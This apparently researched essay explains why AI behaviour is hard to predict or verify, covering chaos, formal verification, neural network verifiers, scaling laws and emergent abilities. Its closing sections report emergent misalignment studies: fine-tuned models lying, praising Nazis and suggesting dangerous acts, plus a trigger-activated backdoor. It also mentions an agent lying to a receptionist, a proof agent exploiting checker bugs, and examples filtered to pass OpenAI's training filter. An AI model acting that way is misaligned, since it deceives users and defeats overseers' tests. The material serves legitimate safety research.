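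This works for chess because the programmers know exactly what counts as winning. Nobody can be as sure of a learned system's goals, because its training target is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Yampolskiy acknowledges that in harder cases people may not know the system's goal precisely. If they are wrong about it, they may fail to predict even the outcome.

A chess program can only move pieces on a board, which also limits the harm an unexpected move can do. An AI agent asked to get someone an earlier medical appointment might find a cancellation, or it might lie to the receptionist about the person's symptoms. Both routes achieve the goal, so correctly predicting the outcome would not establish that the agent will behave acceptably. Yampolskiy similarly writes that most paths to a desirable result are unsafe or have bad side effects.

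Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility" does not follow, because one can show that a system is safe in some respect by showing that all its actions will stay within certain limits, without predicting exactly what they will be. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but its programmers can make sure that it never plays an illegal one. It is much harder to define "safe" for a general assistant, and harder still to prove that the assistant will always meet that definition, but his argument does not show that either is impossible.

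### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Small errors in a chaotic system, such as the double pendulum, grow exponentially on average, and four quantities determine how long a forecast remains useful:

- δ (small delta) is the error in the starting state.
- Δ (capital delta) is the largest error that a useful forecast can have.
- λ (lambda), known as the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which small errors grow.
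- t is the prediction horizon, the time until the error grows from δ to Δ.

After a time t, the starting error has grown to about δ × e^(λt), where e is about 2.718. The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ. Solving for t with the natural logarithm, ln, gives

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

A thousandfold better measurement divides δ by 1,000. This adds ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, however long the horizon was before.

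One of the simplest chaotic systems starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Small errors double at each step on average, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If a forecaster knows the starting number to within a billionth and can tolerate an error of 0.1, her horizon is about 27 steps. Knowing it a thousand times more accurately would extend this to only 37 steps. To forecast 1,000 steps ahead, she would need to know the starting number to about 300 decimal places.

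Nobody can measure a physical quantity that accurately. The formula also assumes that the forecaster's equations are perfect, but equations for real systems never are. Because λ is an average, some starting states will be easier to forecast from than others.

Gershenson (2011), in *Facing Complexity*, writes that meteorologists understand how the atmosphere works, but that chaos prevents them from forecasting the weather confidently more than a few days ahead, even with more precise data.

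A system's averages may remain predictable for much longer than its exact state. In the example with 4x(1 − x), two starting numbers that differ by a billionth lead to completely different sequences after about 30 steps. Yet for almost any starting number, x will be below 0.1 about 20% of the time in the long run. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day ten years from now, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. Climate depends much more on lasting conditions, such as the amount of sunlight and the composition of the air, than on today's exact winds.

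If those conditions change, the averages will change too, so old records may no longer be a good guide. Even a reliable average can't be used to predict the date of the next flood.

A small event with large effects does not show that a system is chaotic in the mathematical sense, though people often call such systems chaotic. Lohse illustrates this with the sudden opening of the Berlin Wall in November 1989, which resulted from an East German spokesman's improvised answer at a press conference. To demonstrate chaos, one would need a mathematical model that describes the system adequately and in which tiny differences at the start lead to widely different results. Lohse notes that even for stock markets the evidence of chaos is disputed.

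A language model may give a very different answer when somebody changes one word of a prompt, but this alone does not show that errors grow exponentially, as they can in a weather forecast. The developer also has the exact text of any prompt she tests, so there is no measurement error. The comparison with weather is better for a long conversation, because she cannot know exactly what a person will type next, and one different reply may change everything that follows. The same problem may arise when several agents work together, but experiments are needed to find out.

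### What engineers can do about each problem

Engineers can respond to all three problems with simulation, abstraction and simpler design. Simulation means running the system or a model of it, and abstraction means replacing its full description with a cruder one that is easier to analyse.

| Problem | Simulation | Abstraction | Simpler design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | Can show that a program halts, but usually not that it runs for ever | Settles the question for some programs and gives up on others | Limits on time and memory make the question answerable in principle |
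| Intractable | Estimates a failure rate from a sample | Covers many cases at once, often with false alarms | Fewer inputs and interacting parts leave fewer cases |
| Chaotic | Many runs from slightly different starting states show the range of outcomes | Averages may be predictable | Damping and feedback stop small errors from growing |

The kind of problem matters, because intractable problems are often easier in practice than they sound. Tabatabaei Ghomi gives the example of a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 100 towns, and cites an estimate that even a computer made of every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to find it. But this estimate assumes that the computer checks every possible route. Specialised programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points by ruling out huge numbers of routes at once. Other programs quickly find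 routes that are only slightly longer than the shortest, which is usually good enough.

Approximation is less useful for a safety guarantee, since a program that is nearly free of fatal errors may still kill somebody. Engineers can instead choose an abstraction that errs on the side of caution. Suppose a medical pump gives 0.1 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight and accepts weights from 40 to 150 kilograms. Every dose will therefore be between 4 and 15 milligrams. If the safe limit is 20 milligrams, an analyst can show that every dose is within it without testing each weight.

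Now suppose the limit is 14 milligrams and the program halves the dose for anyone over 100 kilograms. The real maximum is 10 milligrams, but an analysis that ignores the halving will still give 15 and raise a false alarm. The analyst can remove the false alarm by considering heavier and lighter patients separately. With many such conditions, the number of cases may grow until the problem is intractable again.

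Simpler design can sometimes remove the problem. If a timer shuts down every program after 60 seconds, nobody needs to solve the halting problem to know that they will all stop. However, the timer will also shut down some programs that were about to finish. Programmers of time-critical systems often accept similar restrictions on how they write code, which make it easier to prove that each task will meet its deadline.

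In a chaotic system, changing the design may help more than measuring better. The horizon is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate at which errors grow, so halving λ doubles the horizon. In the example with a horizon of 27 steps, a thousandfold better measurement would add ten steps, but halving λ would add 27. Feedback can also make a long forecast unnecessary. A driver does not need to predict her exact position on the road an hour from now, because she can keep correcting the steering.

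Gershenson recommends building systems that adapt when prediction fails, and describes traffic lights that respond to the vehicles waiting at them instead of following a timetable based on average traffic. He reports that they reduced waiting times by more than 50%. Adaptation makes it harder to predict when a particular light will turn green, which drivers can usually tolerate. But engineers can still add a fixed rule that conflicting directions never get a green light together, and they can check that rule without predicting the traffic.

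## Formal verification: what has been proved, and about what

An engineer can check by hand that conflicting traffic lights never turn green together. Formal verification extends such checks to larger systems by proving mathematically that a model of the system meets a specification under stated assumptions. A successful proof covers every case the model allows, so it can establish that a whole class of behaviour is absent, which testing only some of the cases cannot do. Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that decides such properties for every program, but an engineer can still write a particular program with its proof in mind.

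In a formal proof, every step is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic (Hales 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). There are so many steps that a computer nearly always does the checking.

### Software that comes with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other programs may do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. It follows that the code is free of some common bugs, such as writing past the end of its allotted memory. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and several hundred lines of assembly code worked correctly. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, including the tools the team had to develop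 for it.

A more recent example, which needed much less human labour, involves Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program, also called a kernel, makes the final check, so a bug in it could let a false proof through. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs that year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof it was asked for, though Breitner has not seen one try without being told to.

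Breitner supervised Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as it wrote con-leche, a new kernel that is now part of Lean, and proved the kernel consistent. De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. It also uses about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

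The proof does not cover the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. To guard against bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to appear in two unrelated compilers to do any damage. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so in principle a bug in the official kernel could have hidden a mistake in con-leche. This is very unlikely, but some checker has to be trusted without being checked itself.

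Amazon's cloud business links proof to code more loosely for Cedar, its language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then run the model and the real code on the same inputs and compare the results. The proof is about the model, and only testing connects it to the code that customers use.

### A network small enough to check by hand

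Neural networks are harder to verify, because nobody wrote their rules for reasons that a proof could follow. Much of the research concerns networks built from ReLU units. ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive, and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 1.5. The proof method that needs the least computation, interval bounds, tracks only the smallest and largest values that each unit can produce. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the specification, because the method ignores that both units receive the same x and so cannot both be large at once.

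Splitting the problem at zero gives the exact answer:

- If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0. Then y = x, which is between 0 and 1.
- If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0. Then y = −x, which is also between 0 and 1.

The true range is 0 to 1, and the specification holds. But if a network contains n such pairs, each with its own input, and later layers mix their outputs, there may be up to 2ⁿ combinations to consider, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for n = 300.

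Linear bounds often make splitting unnecessary because they keep track of how each unit depends on x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and leaves exactly 1, which proves that y is at most 1.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that determining whether a ReLU network can violate a specification is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works for every network. Confirming that a given input violates the specification is easy. But a method that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

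Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving such a puzzle means setting each variable to 1 (true) or 0 (false) so that every condition on a list holds. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. With one such unit for each condition, the outputs add up to the number of failed conditions. Extra units can exclude inputs other than 0 and 1. Proving that the sum never reaches zero therefore proves that the puzzle has no solution.

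### What verifiers can handle

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the networks that people train may be easier. The best evidence comes from an annual competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) to 138 million. These are some of the problems:

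| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The drone stays stable within a certain region |
| Filter for questions to chatbots | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence get the same label |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | The turn advice is acceptable over a range of aircraft states |
| Classifier for small photos | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
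| Classifier for larger photos | 138 million | The label stays the same if certain pixels change, from one to all 150,528 |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (94%) in the main part of the competition, usually within seconds or minutes. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

That is impressive, but it does not mean that verifiers could settle 94% of the questions a developer might ask, because researchers often adapt the problems they propose to what the tools can attempt. For one set, they cut down two vision transformers, which resemble language models in design, to at most 76,000 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Difficulty also depends on how much the input can vary. One image-generating network had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs,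 so its input could vary in far fewer ways than a photo of 150,528 pixels.

Tools also still fail to find proofs for many individual inputs. One classifier, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 85% of small photos correctly. The winning tool could prove for only 60% of the photos that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2/255 in each pixel's value. For another 14%, it had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

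Even a completed proof may cover less than its description suggests. In the drone problem, a small neural network is trained to approximate the drone's real motion, so the proof is about a controller flying an approximate drone. In the chatbot problem, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verification examines only the small filter that reads them. The researchers generated variations of each sentence and drew a box around the resulting numbers. A rewording they did not generate could fall outside the box, where nothing has been proved.

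Verifiers also tend to assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds numbers as it runs the network. Ladner and colleagues warn that a case very close to the limit may change from safe to unsafe depending on how the machine does the arithmetic. The tools also have bugs, and eight of the 13 entrants, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply a proof that a separate program can check whenever they report that a property holds.

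### The programme for guaranteed safe AI

Most of these specifications relate a network's inputs to its outputs. People usually care more about outcomes, such as whether a patient comes to harm. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want proofs about outcomes too. A "guaranteed safe" AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

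1. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it.
2. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier provides a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or at least a reliable bound on the probability that it does not.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none at all, through uninterpretable simulators, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to an encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read.

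They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system. They point out that OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

Nobody can write an exact model of a human being. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should instead contain a set of things people might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. The proof that a medical pump is safe for any patient between 40 and 150 kilograms works the same way. This is a sensible approach to uncertainty, but a set that is too narrow will leave out something people do, and if the set includes everything a determined person could do with a chatbot's advice, hardly any useful advice will be provably safe.

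The world model may also simply be wrong. Suppose that the chance of an error is at most ε at each step. A system that is provably safe for n steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. Somebody also has to establish ε. If they do so by comparing the model's predictions with observations, the zero-failure bound applies, and they need about three million error-free steps to support the one-in-a-million figure with 95% confidence. The same statistical problem therefore remains, but for the world model instead of the AI system.

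### Proofs about models, and about the world

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool gave them a guarantee against bugs in the code, but not against a defective transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

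The threats that worry people most may be even harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects over several years on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation modelled one exceptionally simple cell for 20 minutes. A simulator would also need accurate starting data. Researchers at Google spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

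A commenter on Dickson's essay correctly replies that the actual proposals are much narrower. One of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This can be proved without simulating a body, but it requires a list of forbidden sequences and a rule for comparing orders with it. Machines like this would be well worth having, but the synthesiser could still make dangerous sequences that are not on the list.

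The computer scientist Edward Lee explains the problem by distinguishing scientific models, which are wrong if they don't match the world, from engineering models, which the world is supposed to match. A chip that does not follow its design, for example, is a faulty chip. Software is an engineering model, and chips follow it extremely reliably, which is why a proof about seL4 is so informative about real computers. A model of traffic or of patients is a scientific model, so if real traffic or patients behave differently, the model is wrong.

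Lee also argues that certainty makes learning impossible. Under Bayes' rule, an event with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the evidence. If a car's designers have "proved" that no pedestrian could fit underneath it and program this in as a certainty, the car will assign zero probability to somebody being there, whatever its sensors detect. This is a good reason not to treat a proof's assumptions as certain, but not a reason to avoid proofs, because the designers can be sure that a conclusion follows from their assumptions and still doubt the assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues' own sketch of a self-driving car includes monitors that check whether the assumptions still hold, and a backup system with simpler safety rules in case they do not.

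Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the objection that the world is too complex by arguing that an AI system that could endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This does not follow, because guaranteeing safety requires more knowledge than causing harm. A burglar needs to understand only one way into a building, and can change the plan if a door is locked, but someone who guarantees that the building is secure has to understand every way in. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. Other people can then criticise the assumptions, though an explicit assumption may still be false.

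### Behaviour that is hard to specify

Even with a perfect world model, a developer would still have to decide what to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person receiving it. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. Rueß and Burton attribute such gaps between intention and specification partly to giving systems decisions that used to depend on human intuition or ethical judgement.

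Specifying the behaviour of the whole system can help. No formula defines what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so it is hard to define correctness for a car's vision network. But "the car does not hit anything" is fairly easy to define in terms of positions and speeds.

Another approach is to replace the network with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automatic method that analyses a network trained to add numbers, writes an equivalent Python program, and proves that the program adds any numbers correctly. Addition is an ideal case because everybody agrees on the right answer. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a critic of the programme, argues that software tools with proofs are welcome but cannot substitute for other work on AI safety, and that replacing generally capable AI with them would be uncompetitive.

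Proving that a program resists attack is also easier than proving that it cannot harm anything else. A specification for resisting attack has to describe only the program, but one for harmlessness would have to cover unknown bugs in every machine the program might contact.

### What changes when AI writes the proofs

When Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, getting a strong guarantee about even a simple property of software took a great deal of highly specialised labour. They hoped that AI would take over much of it. This has happened in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, without sleeping, would take a person more than five years.

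The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed four things:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
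4. The proof is valid. Several separately written kernels accepted it, including con-leche.

One of these kernels checked the whole proof in less than 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Computers could do nearly all the work because people had already settled what the hypothesis means.

That step can easily go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra. Its statement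 depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" but warn that careless formalisation would probably do lasting damage.

The blogger regards the existence of Axiom's proof as by far the best evidence that the statement it proves is right. This makes sense, because a mistake in a mathematical statement often makes it false and therefore impossible to prove. But safety specifications tend to become easier to prove when they contain a mistake. For example, an engineer might limit each dose from a medical pump to 20 milligrams but forget to limit how often the pump gives one. An AI system might produce a flawless proof within minutes that the pump meets this specification,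 but the pump could still kill somebody by giving doses too often.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to help with specifications as well, by criticising drafts and finding cases in which two versions conflict. Such criticism might well cover the frequency of doses. People would still have to decide which version they want.

Automating proof work also has limited value for large neural networks. AI can build better verifiers. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was written with Claude in two months and settled 98% as many problems as the winner. But a programmer usually has some reason to think that her program works, and a proof can spell it out. Nobody chose a trained network's weights for a reason, so there may be no concise explanation of why the network never recommends a fatal dose, even if that is true. Most complexity theorists believe that some true statements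 of this kind have no short proof under any system of rules, so even a more skilful prover could not find one.

People can sometimes verify an AI system's output instead of the system itself, and Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows for this. Nobody verified the AI that wrote the Riemann proof, and nobody could have predicted the proof's 17 million lines, but the kernels could still accept or reject it. The same method works for AI-written software if somebody can state exactly what the software must do. It does not yet work for a chatbot's answer to a question about chest pain, because nobody has formally specified what a good answer is.

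## Experiments on predicting larger, retrained and combined models

Nobody can yet prove much about how a large language model will answer its users, so developers also predict how a new system will behave from measurements of existing ones. The new system may be a larger model, an existing model after further training, or several models working together. Researchers can test these predictions by building the new system, comparing its behaviour with the forecast, and changing one thing at a time to find out why the two differ.

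### The loss of a larger model

A developer can train many small models before paying for a very large one. She can predict the large model's loss better than anything else about it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. For each word, the training program calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, and the loss is the average of these values. A model that always gave the right word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

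Loss usually falls smoothly as the developer spends more compute, C, which is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. Researchers call the formula for this a scaling law:

L(C) = aC⁻ᵇ + c

Here c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used, because no model can predict every word of a text. She finds a, b and c by fitting the curve to her small models. Suppose c is 1.7 and a small model has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.8 above the minimum. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts this excess by 30%, then ten thousand times as much compute cuts it to 0.8 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.19, and the large model should have a loss of about 1.89.

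OpenAI described such a forecast in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It fitted the curve to models with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made the forecast soon after training began, and predicted the final loss accurately. It also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. When asked to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of its result, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

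The main limit on these predictions is complexity. The training code, data and random seed determine the finished model, so someone with unlimited computing power could work out everything about it in advance. But the only known way to do the full calculation is to train the model. A scaling law avoids that calculation by using smaller models to estimate a single number about the finished one.

### Sudden jumps in ability

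Users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected many abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. They called an ability "emergent" if it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, but the 13-billion-parameter version did much better.

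Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the correct answer is ten words long and an answer earns credit only if every word is right. A model that gets each word right 50% of the time, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 0.5¹⁰ of the time, or 0.1%, and a test of 200 questions would have an 82% chance of finding no correct answers. At 80% per word the model scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 95% it scores 60%. Steady improvement in per-word accuracy can therefore look like a sudden new ability. They found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tasks appeared under two strict scoring rules.

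This explains some jumps well, but the jumps still matter. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the change may seem sudden to a user even if the developer could have predicted it. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, whereas an early mistake in a long sum may make every later step wrong. Nobody has shown that every ability improves smoothly under some finer measure. Where an ability does, the developer's problem was uncertainty, which she can reduce by giving credit for partly correct answers or by running many more tests.

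### Forecasting test scores

Good forecasts of loss do not guarantee good forecasts of test scores. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on how task scores relate to loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. Earlier research cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) also found that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on particular tasks.

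Other methods have had more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits test scores directly to the training budget, without using the loss, and reports predictable trends on several popular benchmarks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a second neural network to predict a model's later test scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual word pieces. Over 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a method that fits an S-shaped curve. The second network also worked on families of models that were not in its training data.

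A forecast that is off by two points is accurate enough to be useful for planning. However, the method relies on scores from earlier in training, so a developer can't use it before training starts. A low average error over 66 tasks also doesn't guarantee a good forecast for a particular dangerous ability, especially since scores on some tasks level off or fall as models grow. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* has the more modest aim of predicting which of several models will do best.

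Progress across the whole field is harder to forecast, because it also depends on inventions nobody has made yet. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters' central estimate was about 13%, but the best score was about 50%.

A more recent test shows that scores near zero are a poor guide to future scores. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive reasoning puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. The difference of nearly 30 points came from how the testers ran the model, which a scaling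 law for the model alone does not account for.

### A surprise from retraining

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning the flaw.

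The researchers then tested the model on other subjects. When they asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. When they wrote that they were bored, it sometimes suggested something dangerous. It also lied more often and repeated more conspiracy theories. Researchers call a model misaligned if it acts against what its developers and users want. They call the spread of misalignment from one narrow bad habit to other behaviour "emergent misalignment".

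Owain Evans, the senior researcher on the project, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had selected, and 6% of the time on a larger set fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o gave almost none in thousands of attempts. Evans recalled that the rate on the eight questions rose to about 60% when the team repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-4.1.

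Perhaps the training had simply damaged the model, so the team trained others on slightly different data:

| Training data | Answers to the open questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning | Often misaligned |
| Secure code for almost the same requests | Misaligned 1–2% of the time at most |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for a security class | Mostly normal |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Rarely misaligned |
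| Insecure code only when the request contains a trigger | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

The comparison with the security class suggests that deceiving the user matters more than the code itself. The trigger experiment is the most worrying for testers because a model could pass every ordinary test and still misbehave whenever a user happens to include the trigger.

The team surveyed other researchers to check whether they would have foreseen the result. When the paper came out, Evans said that participants read a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and judged how surprising each would be. He later told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the participants did not know about the discovery and did not expect it. He called it "a little survey" and gave no numbers, so it is weak evidence about how many experts would have been wrong. But the task was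 easier than predicting the result without a list to choose from.

The researchers did not foresee emergent misalignment either. Betley explains in *finding emergent misalignment* that the experiment was meant to test whether a model knows that it writes insecure code. Betley happened to ask the model how well it agreed with human values, and it gave itself a surprisingly low rating. A colleague suggested checking whether this was true, and one of their questions eventually drew a clearly misaligned answer. The final wording of that question produces such answers only about 5% of the time, and Betley had asked it far fewer than a hundred times. The effect is also very weak with 2,000 training examples. Betley had already removed suspicious-looking examples to get past OpenAI's automatic filter, and a slightly stricter filter might have prevented the discovery.

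Ignorance limited Betley's team, because they had not planned to test for broad misalignment. The people surveyed had read about that possibility but misjudged its likelihood, so their limit was uncertainty.

### What causes emergent misalignment

Evans offers an intuitive explanation. Fine-tuning a model to write more insecure code could change it in two ways. It could learn a narrow habit, or the character of the assistant it plays could become more malicious in general. An assistant that is kind except when writing Python code would be unlike almost anything in the text that the model first learned from, so the general change may be easier to learn.

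Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reported evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, but correct advice on the same subjects did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank.

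They then examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, one that they labelled "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and it sometimes revealed a problem before their ordinary tests did. It is a promising warning sign, but developers can check for it only after doing at least some of the training.

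Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model acquires a generally evil character. They measured how far the original model's internal activity on a new prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. This distance predicted how malicious the retrained model's answers would be, and prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Models that were merely instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

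These findings are evidence against a complete change of character, but they are consistent with a partial one. Evans had also noticed that misaligned answers were much more common when a prompt looked like the training examples. He suggests that the old helpful character survives alongside the new one, and that unfamiliar code is more likely to bring out the new one.

### Can developers now predict it?

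Li and colleagues reported a strong correlation of −0.73, but only for predicting which prompts would be worst affected by training data already known to be harmful. A developer with a new dataset first needs to know whether it will cause misalignment at all. The correlation also describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, measured in whichever layer of the network gave the best result, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate.

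Li and colleagues made small changes to questions by rephrasing them or adding random word pieces to the end. The answers changed a great deal, and the distance was almost useless for predicting how. A formula that accounts for the direction of the difference did better, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. But the researchers fitted it to answers from models they had already retrained, so it did not predict the answers before training.

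*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tests a method that uses a dataset and a model to forecast, before training, how the model will behave afterwards. In one experiment, the method predicted an unintended behaviour at a rate of 23.2%, and the rate after training was 63.4%. The forecast correctly warned of a large change but was far too low to use as an estimate of the rate. Searches of the data for suspicious words or meanings found nothing. The method took about 10% to 27% of the computing time of training, so it could be a quick way to choose which datasets to examine more closely.

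In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 read descriptions of the tests and predicted how training one tendency into a model would change its other tendencies. Claude's best forecasts correlated with the results at only about 0.35. Retraining a different model and measuring the changes was a better guide, which suggests that experiments are more reliable than theories for now.

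Prediction is easier after a few training runs. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how strongly models learned a behaviour in the area they were trained on with how far it spread to other areas. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the results fell close to a straight line for several families of models. A developer who has measured that line can estimate the spread from how well the model has learned its task. She cannot count on ordinary adjustments to the training to reduce the spread without also weakening the learning. But when the researchers trained only the last three layers of the network, the models could learn the task without the unsafe spread. The developer would therefore need to check the line again after changing the training method.

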